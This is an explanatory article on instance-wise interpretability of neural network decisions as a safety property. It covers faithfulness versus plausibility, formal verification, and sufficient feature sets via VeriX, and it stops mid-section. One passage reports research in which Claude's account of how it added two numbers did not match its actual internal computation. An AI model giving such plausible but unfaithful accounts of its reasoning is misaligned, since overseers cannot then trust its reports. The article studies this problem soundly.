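# Instance-wise interpretability of neural network decisions as a safety property

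## What it means to explain one decision of a neural network

Instance-wise interpretability is the requirement that each decision of a neural network come with an adequate explanation. It belongs to the study of neural network safety, where researchers try to specify what a safe network must do and then check whether a given network does it. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, list it as a safety property alongside robustness, the requirement that small changes to an input not change the decision. Their reasoning draws on aviation and car-making, where a manufacturer has to show an authority before release that a product behaves correctly, and investigators have to be able to explain any unexpected behavior afterward.

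Even an accurate network's decisions need explaining. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) describes hospital records on which neural networks predicted deaths from pneumonia much better than older methods did. In those records, patients with a history of asthma died less often because doctors knew they were in danger and treated them sooner. A network that learned this pattern would rate asthmatics as low-risk and still score well on the records.

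### The network and its decision

Mathematically, a trained network is a function f from features to a decision. The features are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the entries in a loan application, or a numerical code for each word in a sentence. The network passes them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a nonlinear function to the result, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. A classifier's last layer holds one number per possible label, and the label with the largest number is the decision.

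Anyone with a network's weights can repeat the computation behind any output and print every operation. This would explain the output exactly, but as Camburu remarks, it would be of no use to a human. A useful explanation has to be much smaller than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out.

A network with three inputs is small enough to check by hand. Let x1, x2 and x3 each lie between 0 and 1, and let the score be

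g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2·x3.

The network outputs "accept" if g exceeds 0.5 and "reject" otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so g = 1.2 and the network accepts. Somebody who has to answer for that decision would want to know whether the network would have accepted without x3, how low x1 could have gone, and whether small measurement errors in the inputs could have changed the answer. Arithmetic is enough to answer these questions here. Setting x3 to 0 gives g = 1, so the network still accepts. Lowering x1 to 0.3 instead gives g = 0.5, so it rejects. In a network with millions of weights, nobody can work out such answers by reading the formula.

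Explaining this acceptance differs from explaining the whole network. A fair summary of the network would be that x1 and x2 must be high together and that x3 adds a little. The network accepts the input (0.7, 0.7, 1) with a score of 0.6, but if x3 were 0, the score would drop to 0.4 and the network would reject it. So x3 decides this second acceptance, though it made no difference to the first. An applicant could not tell from the summary which of the two cases was theirs.

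Huang and colleagues make the same distinction formally. They define a model explanation as a simpler function that can stand in for f, with some loss. An instance-wise explanation is another representation of the single input x, with no more numbers than x has, that should help a user understand f(x). This definition is very permissive, since even the average of the three inputs would qualify, though it explains nothing. Camburu doubts that the second kind of explanation can be reliably derived from the first, for instance by training a decision tree to imitate the network and reading off the branch for the input in question, because a simple model can hardly capture every irregularity of a highly nonlinear one, and that input may be one of the irregularities.

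The term "instance-wise" entered interpretability from feature selection. Earlier methods selected one set of variables for a whole data set. In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues proposed selecting features separately for each input, which they called instancewise feature selection. *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation* (2021) credits their method, L2X, as the first of its kind. L2X trains a second network on many inputs to pick the k features that carry the most information about the model's output, where the user sets k. In one of the test data sets, the first feature determines whether an input follows a rule that uses features 2 to 5 or one that uses features 6 to 9. A single selection for the whole data set would have to include all nine features, though for each input, four of them have no effect on the output. INVASE, which *Explaining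 by Removing* (2020) describes as a close relative of L2X, also learns a selector but lets the number of selected features vary between inputs. *From Pixels to Perception* (2025) still uses "instance-wise feature selection" as the name of a subfield. The safety literature uses "instance-wise" more broadly, for any explanation of a single decision.

### The forms an explanation takes

For the acceptance of (1, 1, 1), the main forms would look like this:

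- A set of features: x1 and x2, which in this case a verifier can prove to be enough for the decision.
- Importance scores: one number each for x1, x2 and x3, measuring its part in the 1.2, by one of several competing formulas.
- A counterfactual: had x1 been 0.3, with the rest unchanged, the network would have rejected.
- A text: "accepted because the first two values were both high".
- A trace of internal steps: the ReLU unit produced 1, x3 added 0.2, and the total passed 0.5.

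Explanations of a single decision can answer different questions. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes a "why" question, about the output the network gave, from a "why not" question, about an output it did not give. For example, a rejected applicant is probably asking why the network did not accept them.

Text is now the most common form of explanation for language models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text justifications from chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Traces are newer and harder to produce. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the attribution graph, a diagram of the computational steps behind a language model's output on one prompt. The researchers build the graph from a "replacement model", in which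 more readable components replace parts of the original that they were trained to approximate, so even a trace describes something slightly different from the network in use.

Feature sets and importance scores are different kinds of explanation, as Camburu shows with an imaginary program that rates film reviews. The program returns 0.9 if the review contains "very good"; otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice"; otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good"; and otherwise 0. For the review "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7. The smallest set of words that yields this rating is "nice" alone. Shapley values, a standard scoring method, give "nice" 0.4 and "good" 0.3. "Good" gets a score because it would have determined the rating if "nice" had been missing, even though it played no part in the actual run. Both explanations describe the program accurately, so asking for "the" explanation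 of a decision is ambiguous even for a program this simple.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that many papers had conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. The vocabulary remains unsettled. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found that papers used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity.

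A plausible explanation of a decision may not describe how the network made it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed the internal steps of the company's language model Claude as it added 36 and 59 to get 95. They found two computations running in parallel, one producing a rough size for the total and the other its exact last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it does not match the steps the researchers found. Anthropic also states that its method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Still, finding a different procedure is stronger evidence than only failing to find carrying.

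A mismatch between the explanation and the model's reasoning is harmless when the task is a sum. But Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive when the answer was wrong.

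Asking people to rate explanations will not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the outputs with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model reached its decisions. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps someone reach their goal, as a third quality to measure separately. A faithful explanation can also reveal reasoning that is wrong about the world. If a network rates a patient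 as low-risk because the patient has asthma, the faithful explanation is alarming because it shows that the network really does treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether an explanation is faithful by whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. An observer told that the network accepted (1, 1, 1) because of x1 and x2 would correctly expect it to accept (1, 1, 0) as well, while one told that it did so because of x3 would guess wrong. The test is sensible and practical, but it only measures behaviour. In the case of 36 + 59, an observer already expects correct sums, so neither the true account of the steps nor the false one would improve their predictions, and the test could not distinguish between them.

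Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, because any explanation simplifies. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This standard is reasonable for research but awkward for somebody who must approve a particular decision, since a method that is usually faithful may have failed in that case.

### What counts as a property, and what a verifier does

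Verification, the part of the field that aims at mathematical proof, needs requirements in a stricter form. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual form, which pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs. The property holds if every input in the region defined by the first condition produces an output that meets the second. A test checks one input and leaves the rest of the region unexamined, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the property for the whole region. It usually searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the output condition. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

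Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. Take an input x with label y and a radius ε. The network is locally robust at x if it gives the label y to every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most ε. For the three-input network at (1, 1, 1), no feature can rise any further, and lowering a feature never raises g, so the worst case has all three at 1 − ε. There, for ε up to 0.5,

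g = (1 − 2ε) + 0.2·(1 − ε) = 1.2 − 2.2ε,

which stays above 0.5 as long as ε is below about 0.318. At radius 0.3 the acceptance is robust, with a worst score of 0.54. At radius 0.35 it is not: the input (0.65, 0.65, 0.65) scores 0.43, and the network rejects it. This answers the question about faulty measurements. It does not tell anyone which features the acceptance depended on.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier as returning one of three results: proved, refuted by a specific input, or inconclusive. The paper calls the refuting input a counterfactual, and like a counterfactual explanation, it is a changed input on which the decision differs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. In that paper, it is complete if it is never inconclusive. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead define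 completeness as confirming every true claim. By their definition, a program that searches for counterexamples and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete. It is not sound, however, because it may have missed one, and soundness is essential for safety.

Sound verifiers can be incomplete because they approximate to save computation. Suppose a method tracks only the lowest and highest value that each quantity can take. Given x between 0 and 1, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1. This is true but much too loose, because x − x is always 0. If the property required the result to stay above −0.5, the method could not confirm it and would return "inconclusive". These errors accumulate through the layers, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies the loss of precision as the reason incomplete verifiers struggle with deep networks. Complete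 verifiers avoid this looseness, but their running time can grow exponentially. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite years of speed-ups, hard cases often remain unsolvable with any reasonable amount of computation.

Even a finished proof covers slightly less than it appears to, because verifiers model the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network runs on hardware that rounds. Szász and colleagues give an example in double-precision arithmetic, rounding downwards: 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order of operations can vary between machines, and sometimes between runs. The researchers built networks that behave correctly in exact arithmetic but incorrectly in a chosen computing environment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. These networks were deliberate attacks, and rounding will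 rarely do so much damage by accident. But a certificate for a network from an untrusted source has to specify the machine it covers.

Local robustness suits this machinery because both of its conditions are formulas about numbers. The same is true of neighbouring properties in Huang and colleagues' catalogue, such as the range of outputs a region of inputs can produce, or the maximum rate at which the output can change. Their formula for instance-wise interpretability, however, depends on human judgement, because an explanation counts as valid if human users would rank it highly enough.

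## Stating the requirement: what makes an explanation valid

Huang and colleagues state the requirement in two steps. They first assume a function, eval_H, that scores explanations. Given an input x and an explanation e, it returns a number between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that people consider e a better explanation of x. They then call an explanation valid if its score comes close enough to 1:

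eval_H(x, expl(f, x)) > 1 − τ.

Here f is the network's function, x is the input, and expl(f, x) is the explanation, a list of numbers, that some method produces for the decision on x. H stands for the human judges. The tolerance τ, which Huang and colleagues write as ε, is a positive number that sets how far below full approval an explanation may fall. With τ = 0.1, an explanation passes if it scores above 0.9. In their example, a method highlights part of an image, and people rank the different highlightings.

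Huang and colleagues call the score a probability but don't say what event it refers to. A natural reading is that the score is the share of people who would approve the explanation, but the paper doesn't specify who the judges are or what question they answer. The best of ten bad highlightings would still rank first, so a threshold of 0.9 is meaningful only if people judge each explanation on an absolute scale rather than just ranking them.

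### The neighbouring properties

The survey's other properties are all defined over a region of inputs. The three-input network from earlier computes g = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.2·x3 and accepts when g exceeds 0.5. The region in this example is the inputs within radius 0.3 of (1, 1, 1), where the acceptance is robust. Reachability concerns the exact set of outputs that the network can produce from the region, which here is every score from 0.54 to 1.2. The interval property requires only a range that contains all those outputs, such as 0.5 to 1.3. The Lipschitz property limits how fast the output can change relative to the input. The fastest rate in this region is 2.2, because lowering all three features by the same amount lowers the score by 2.2 times that amount.

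One of these properties can imply another. If the rate is at most 2.2 and no feature moves by more than 0.3, the score stays within 0.66 of 1.2, between 0.54 and 1.86. That whole range is above 0.5, so robustness follows. Each step is a statement about every input in the region, so a verifier can check it. A verifier cannot check the condition eval_H(x, e) > 0.9, because it has no region to search and no formula on its left-hand side.

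Robustness originally depended on human judgement too. Huang and colleagues define an adversarial example as a slightly changed input that a person would still label as before but the network labels differently, and they write the person's judgement as a function too. Researchers made this checkable by replacing the person's judgement with a distance, assuming that two inputs a very small distance apart look the same to people. The assumption is crude, but it turns the requirement into a formula. Huang and colleagues make this comparison with robustness themselves and concede that the ranking of explanations is hard to approximate, but they offer no substitute for it.

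### What the human ranking measures

The more serious problem is that eval_H takes only x and e as arguments, so f enters the formula only through the explanation method. Suppose a second network accepts whenever x3 exceeds 0.5 and ignores the other two features. Both networks accept (1, 1, 1). If a method explains both acceptances with "x1 and x2 were high", eval_H returns the same number for both, so the explanation is valid for both networks or for neither, even though it is true of the first and false of the second. The definition therefore measures plausibility, and a false explanation passes if it is convincing.

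Judging explanations by their plausibility can also lead people to reject a true one. A doctor may well give "low risk, because the patient has asthma" a very low score. For this reason, Subhash and colleagues refuse to count plausibility and convincingness as properties of explanations. They argue that an explanation looks implausible because either the explanation method or the network has gone wrong, and that in the second case the explanation has correctly revealed the network's fault.

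An obvious fix is to give the scoring function the network as a third argument. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses a function that takes a network, test inputs and a description, and scores how reliable the description is. Those descriptions are of single neurons, but a function of the same form can score explanations of single decisions. Adding the network changes little if people are the judges, though. As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, people cannot see whether an explanation matches how a network works, so the score has to be based on something other than their opinion.

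The definition also covers only one input at a time. A valid explanation at (1, 1, 1) implies nothing about (0.99, 1, 1), and somebody would have to collect ratings for each decision, even for a system that makes thousands a day. An operator would more likely want to know what fraction of decisions are adequately explained over the system's use, which the definition does not address.

The definition still has some merit, because an explanation that nobody understands fails its purpose, and no calculation on the network will reveal that failure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires explanations of a model's internal workings to be faithful, legible, and broad enough to hold beyond the examples on which researchers found them. It argues that no two of the three are enough, since a faithful account of a circuit, for example, can be too large for anyone to follow. Even a short list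 of numbers can be hard to understand. A Shapley value is a weighted average of what a feature adds to every possible subset of the other features, and Camburu suspects that people shown these values simply look at which are biggest and whether each is positive or negative.

The asthma explanation fails if the judges are asked "Is this a good reason?" but passes if they are asked "Can you tell what this explanation claims about the network?" With the second question, the formula is a fair test of legibility, but clear explanations that are false also pass. Legibility is therefore one condition that a valid explanation must meet, and other conditions must establish that the explanation is true.

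### Requirements that can turn out false

An explanation must make a claim before it can be true. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) requires three parts: a piece of the model, a hypothesis about what that piece does, and evidence that the hypothesis is true of the model. A map of important pixels contains no hypothesis, so by this standard it is not yet an explanation, though it may serve as evidence for a hypothesis. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) defines an explanation as a description that predicts the model's output over a stated range of inputs. Its example is a classifier for cows and camels that ignores the animal and distinguishes meadow from desert. Anyone can check the predictions that follow from this description, such as what the classifier will do with a cow on sand. The description is also hard to vary, because the predictions fail if "airplane" replaces "meadow".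 Its truth doesn't depend on whether a famous pathologist or a student offers it.

The names of such requirements are a poor guide to their content, and "complete" is the worst case. A complete verifier always settles whether a property holds. A complete set of importance scores adds up to the difference between the output for x and the output for a baseline, a reference input such as an all-black image. A complete ranking of features has no ties. Subhash and colleagues found "completeness" also used for whether a set of concepts retains enough information to predict as well as the full input does. They sort the formulas they collected into four groups by what each measures: how much the explanation changes when something else changes, how well it captures the model's behaviour, how much effort it takes to understand, and whether its quality is the same for different groups of inputs. It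 therefore helps to include the formula in a specification and treat the name only as a label.

Five requirements cover most of what people have in mind when they ask for a valid explanation.

**Sufficiency.** A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed preserves the decision under every allowed change to the other features. The set {x1, x2} is sufficient for the acceptance of (1, 1, 1), because the score is at least 1 for any x3. Camburu uses a weaker version, which requires only that the prediction stay the same under one change, replacing the other features with baseline values. With a baseline of 0.5, the set {x1} passes this weaker test, since (1, 0.5, 0.5) scores 0.6 and the network accepts. But {x1} is not sufficient, because if x2 falls to 0, the score is at most 0.2 and the network rejects.

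Other formulas measure sufficiency by degree. One that Subhash and colleagues describe keeps the chosen features, sets the rest to the baseline, and records how far the output moves, so lower is better. Its companion, "comprehensiveness", removes the chosen features instead, so higher is better. With a baseline of 0, {x1, x2} scores 0.2 on the first measure and 1.0 on the second, while {x3} scores 1.0 and 0.2, so {x1, x2} does better on both, as common sense suggests. But the whole input scores 0 and 1.2, the best possible result on both, so these measures are only fair for comparing sets of the same size.

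**Minimality.** A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. Camburu adds this condition to rule out the whole input as a trivial answer, but sometimes no smaller set is sufficient. For example, the input (0.7, 0.7, 1) is accepted, but changing any one feature can lead to rejection, so the only sufficient set contains all three features and the explanation adds no information.

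A minimal set can also leave out too much. Camburu imagines a program that adds up the opinions in a beer review. Given "The beer has an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste", it counts 1 for the appearance, 0.6 for the smell and −0.6 for the taste, and returns 1. "Amazing" and "appearance" alone produce the same result, so they form the minimal set. That set doesn't show that the program also counted the good smell and the bad taste, which cancelled each other out.

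**Faithfulness to a stated question.** At (1, 1, 1), x3 matters to the score but not to the decision. An explanation that leaves out x3 is therefore faithful if it is meant to explain the decision but not if it is meant to explain the score, so a faithfulness requirement has to specify which question the explanation answers.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, a user who sees only the importance scores for one input cannot be sure of doing better than guessing how the network behaves nearby. Suppose, for example, that the user wants to know whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "it rises" with probability p is right with probability p when the output rises and 1 − p when it falls, and these add up to 1. No rule based on the scores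 can guarantee a higher sum across all networks of both kinds. The class of methods includes SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the network's rate of change along a line from the baseline to the input. The proof needs a fairly rich set of possible networks, which ordinary ReLU networks provide.

A single input x between 0 and 1 shows why. Suppose one network returns x, and another returns 2x up to x = 1/3 and 1 − x after that. Both return 0 at a baseline of 0 and 0.5 at x = 0.5. Scores in this class have to add up to the difference between those two outputs, so the only feature gets a score of 0.5 in both networks. But raising x to 0.6 raises the first network's output to 0.6 and lowers the second's to 0.4. An applicant who took the positive score as advice to raise x would do well with the first network and badly with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues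 recommend deciding on the question first and then running the network many times on inputs relevant to it, which can work better than a complex scoring method.

An explanation should be **stable**, meaning that it should not change much when the input changes slightly. People tend to assume that an explanation for one case applies to others that look the same to them, so they may act wrongly when it doesn't.

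**Usefulness to a person.** People who have the explanation should do some stated task better than people without it. Only a trial with people can show this.

The table compares these requirements with the human ranking.

| Requirement | What it quantifies over | What decides it | A trivial explanation that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ranking | one input and one explanation | people | a convincing falsehood |
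| Sufficiency | all allowed values of the features outside the set | proof; sampling can only refute it or estimate how often it holds | the whole input |
| Minimality | each feature in the set | proof, with one counterexample per feature | the whole input, if the decision needs every feature |
| Faithfulness to a stated question | all inputs that the question covers | proof or sampling | a printout of the entire computation |
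| Stability | all inputs near x | proof or sampling | the same explanation for every input |
| Usefulness to a person | the people and cases in the task | people | a mark that shows only whether the answer is right |

The last column is a good reason not to rely on any one requirement alone. But requirements can also conflict.

### When two requirements conflict

A specification's requirements for a minimal sufficient set and for stability can conflict. For inputs of the form (a, a, 1) to the three-input network, the score without x3 is 2a − 1. At a = 0.76 this is 0.52, so the network would accept the input for any value of x3, and the minimal set is {x1, x2}. At a = 0.75 it is exactly 0.5, which is not enough, and the minimal set becomes {x1, x2, x3}. The explanation gains a feature even though the network accepts both inputs, with nearly equal scores of 0.72 and 0.70.

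Two of the formulas that Subhash and colleagues collect put numbers on this. Write E(x) for the explanation of x, here a list with a 1 for each feature that the set includes and a 0 for the others. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r of the input:

max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.

Local stability divides each change by the distance that caused it:

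max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over the same inputs.

Despite the name, a high local stability value means an unstable explanation. The change from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1) has size 1. The nearest input to (0.76, 0.76, 1) at which the set has to include x3 is about 0.014 away, so for any r larger than that, max-sensitivity is 1 and local stability is about 71. Closer to the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, local stability grows without limit. No method that always reports the minimal set can keep it below a fixed threshold, because the network itself has a boundary at that line and a faithful report has to show it.

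Naming all three features for every input in this range would be perfectly stable and still sufficient, but it would give up minimality. Adding x3 a little earlier, say once x1 + x2 falls below 1.6, only moves the jump. Another option is to average the explanations of nearby inputs. Subhash and colleagues report that averaging can improve both stability and faithfulness when the explanation changes much faster than the network does, because the excess change is itself a form of unfaithfulness. They also cite experiments in which averaging made explanations much less faithful. Averaging feature sets would also give x3 a value of about a half near the boundary, and a verifier cannot check the claim that "x3 half belongs to the set".

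A similar conflict arises when an organisation retrains its network. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that when some features are strongly correlated, no ranking of features can be faithful to each trained model, the same for all of them, and free of ties. This is because two training runs can produce one model that relies more on feature j and another that relies more on feature k. A ranking without ties has to put one of these features above the other, say j above k, so if the same ranking is used for both models, it is wrong about the second model. They also checked the theorem by computer, using the proof language Lean.

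Their example is a lender that has to tell refused applicants the main reason. Income and the ratio of debt to income are correlated, so the lender might cite insufficient income or excessive debt depending on the random seed. The theorem concerns importance over a whole model, but the same four-line argument applies to a single decision whenever two retrained networks rank the features differently on that input. In the lending example, 28% of the stated reasons changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, but none did at 0.5 to 0.7, where one feature was clearly more important.

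Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the importance scores of 25 or more retrained models and reporting near-equal features as tied, so that the notice names income and debt jointly. This gives the lender a consistent notice but is less satisfactory for the applicant, because the refusal came from one model and the average describes many models, most of which never ran on the application.

When two properties conflict by degree, a specification can limit one and optimize the other within that limit. Subhash and colleagues describe such a measure for faithfulness and length, which finds the smallest number of features that keeps the expected error below a tolerance that someone has to choose.

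### Starting from the harm

The choice of requirement depends on what would go wrong if the explanation were false or missing. Camburu notes that an unfaithful explanation can lead people to trust a dangerous model or distrust a sound one. Other harms vary widely from one use to another.

A refused loan applicant who gets a false explanation may spend months changing the wrong thing, so every change the explanation lists has to work. If the three-input network rejects (0.7, 0.7, 0) with a score of 0.4, the advice "raise x3 to 1" is correct, and one run of the network confirms a new score of 0.6. But if x1 and x2 have each fallen to 0.65 by the time the applicant returns, the score is 0.5 and the network rejects again. A careful specification would require the advice to hold for every input within some radius of the advised one. Here the advice holds only for radii below about 0.045, which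 may be too small to be useful.

Subhash and colleagues contrast the applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions to make discoveries. Sufficiency is more useful to the scientist than minimality, because she may miss a discovery if the explanation leaves out a feature. She has time to read a long list and can rule out false leads with her own knowledge.

In the pneumonia example, the danger for a hospital is that the network treats asthma as a sign of low risk and nobody notices. A proof of sufficiency may not reveal this. If a network rates patients as low-risk when they are under 40 or have asthma, then for an asthmatic patient of 30, age alone is a minimal sufficient set. That explanation is short and provably correct, but it omits asthma. To detect the problem, the hospital would have to ask for every minimal sufficient set, or ask whether asthma alone could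 have produced the rating.

In other settings the worst outcome is having no explanation, for instance when an applicant needs one to contest a refusal. A demanding requirement can then leave the applicant without one. A verifier may be unable to finish proving that a set is minimal, but able to prove that a larger set is sufficient, and the larger set is more useful to the applicant than no explanation. The specification should define which weaker explanation is acceptable in that case.

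Harm can also fall mainly on one group. Suppose that explanations are correct for 98% of the decisions about nine-tenths of a hospital's patients, and for 60% of the decisions about the rest. The overall rate is still 94%, so the system would meet a requirement of 90% on average but fail a requirement of 90% for each group. Subhash and colleagues collect formulas for measuring such gaps between groups, and report that closing the gap can lower the overall rate. Some researchers therefore propose making explanations for the worst-served group as faithful as possible.

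## Proving that a set of features is enough for the decision

Sufficiency suits a verifier better than the other requirements an explanation may have to meet because, like robustness, it pairs a condition on inputs with a condition on outputs.

### When the other features may take any value

Let f(x) be the decision on the input x, and let S be a set of features. S is sufficient if

for every input x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) = f(x).

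In words, no input that agrees with x on S gets a different decision. S is also minimal if

for every i in S there is an input x′ with x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all other j in S, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

Each feature in a minimal set therefore has at least one input that shows why it is needed. To check that a sufficient set S is minimal, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. If a smaller subset of S were sufficient, then removing from S any one feature outside that subset would also leave a sufficient set.

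Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, defined these sets for classifiers that calculate the probability of a label from the features. They called them prime-implicant explanations, after a term from logic. Their example decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: work experience, first-time application, a passed entrance exam and good grades. It admits a student who has all four, and three different sets are minimal and sufficient for that decision:

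- work experience and good grades
- work experience, first-time application and the exam
- first-time application, the exam and good grades

The second and third sets are minimal, although each has three features and the first has only two.

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) computed such sets for neural networks and called them abductive explanations. The term "sufficient reason" came later, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) confirms that all three names refer to the same thing.

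Letting the other features take any value tends to make the sets large. Ignatiev and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer of 15 or 20 units to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. The minimal sets contained on average 64% of the 784 pixels in each image. An explanation that lists about 500 pixels is correct, but it rules out few pixels as unnecessary. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* that the problem is worse for text. If the numbers that encode each word may take any value, usually no set smaller than the whole text is sufficient.

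### When the changes have a limit

The usual remedy is to let each of the other features move by at most ε. The condition for sufficiency becomes

for every input x′: if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, and |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all other i, then f(x′) = f(x).

S is minimal if, in addition,

for every i in S there is an input x′ with x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all other j in S, |x′ₖ − xₖ| ≤ ε for k = i and for every k outside S, and f(x′) ≠ f(x).

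In the second condition, x′ may differ from the original input in feature i and in any of the features outside S. A feature can therefore belong to a minimal set even if changing it alone would not change the decision.

*VERIX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses this definition in a system that computes such sets for image networks. For networks that output a quantity, such as a distance, the paper replaces f(x′) = f(x) with the requirement that the two outputs differ by no more than a chosen amount. *FAME* (2026) also builds on this definition.

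A set of features is sufficient for a decision if the decision is locally robust to changes in the other features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) observe in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* that any verifier that can hold features fixed can therefore check sufficiency. They report that methods allowing unlimited changes could handle networks with about 20 ReLU units. By limiting the changes and using an existing verifier, they explained decisions of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units.

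### The deletion algorithm

VeriX finds a minimal set by trying to do without each feature in turn. Wu and colleagues adapted the procedure from a 1991 method for finding out which constraints make a linear program unsolvable. It works as follows:

1. Fix every feature at its value in x, and choose an order in which to try them.
2. Free the next feature. Ask the verifier whether the decision stays the same for all changes of up to ε to this feature and to those already free.
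3. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the feature free for good.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, fix the feature again, put it in the explanation, and store the counterexample as the counterfactual for that feature.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no feature is left to try.

For the three-input network, the worst case always has the free features as low as they can go. With the input (1, 1, 1), a radius of 0.4 and the order x1, x2, x3, the algorithm runs like this:

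| Feature tried | Features free to move | Lowest score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x1 | 0.8 | x1 stays free |
| x2 | x1 and x2 | 0.4 | x2 joins the explanation, with the counterfactual (0.6, 0.6, 1) |
| x3 | x1 and x3 | 0.72 | x3 stays free |

The explanation is {x2}. If the algorithm tries x2 before x1, the same reasoning gives {x1}. Both answers are correct, because the decision stays the same if either feature drops by 0.4 but changes if both do.

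At a radius of 0.2, the algorithm frees all three features because the worst input, (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), still scores 0.76. The explanation is therefore empty. At a radius of 1, lowering either x1 or x2 alone to 0 gives a score of 0.2, so the explanation includes both features. The algorithm frees x3 because (1, 1, 0) scores 1. The result is {x1, x2}, the same as for unlimited changes, since no feature can move by more than 1.

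The final set is sufficient as long as the verifier is sound. The algorithm frees a feature only after the verifier proves that this feature and all those freed earlier can vary together without changing the decision. The last such proof covers every feature outside the set, which is what sufficiency requires.

Minimality also needs a complete verifier. With one, the algorithm keeps a feature only when the verifier has found a real counterexample, which changes only the feature being tested and those already free. Those already free stay free, so the counterexample still shows at the end that the explanation needs the feature, and a single pass is enough. An incomplete verifier may return "inconclusive", or run out of time, on a feature that does not matter. The algorithm has to keep that feature, so the set remains sufficient but may be larger than necessary. According to *Faster Verified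 Explanations for Neural Networks*, researchers rarely achieve minimality on modern networks because of time limits.

The algorithm calls the verifier once per feature, or 784 times for a digit. If the network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, each call is an NP-complete problem, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient set is even harder because it can take exponentially many calls. Ignatiev and colleagues could not find a smallest set for any digit within an hour. They did find smallest sets for small tables of data, but these were only slightly smaller than the minimal sets. For breast cancer records with nine features, the smallest sets averaged 4.9 features and the minimal sets 5.2. A minimal set is therefore usually the more practical choice.

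Some researchers reduce the number of verifier calls by restricting the network's design. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) does this for networks that add up the outputs of small parts, each of which takes only a few features as input. For suitable networks of this kind, the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of features rather than exponentially. But the paper says that every method for finding provably minimal sets depends on verifiers, which still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks.

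### VeriX on digits, traffic signs and a taxiing aircraft

Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on small networks. The digit network had two hidden layers of ten units each and was 92% accurate. The traffic-sign network was convolutional, meaning it applies the same filters all over an image, and recognized ten kinds of sign with 94% accuracy. They compared VeriX with two methods that give no proof. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. Anchors searches for parts of an image that keep the decision the same with high probability when the rest changes at random. The table shows the average explanation size in pixels and the average time to compute an explanation.

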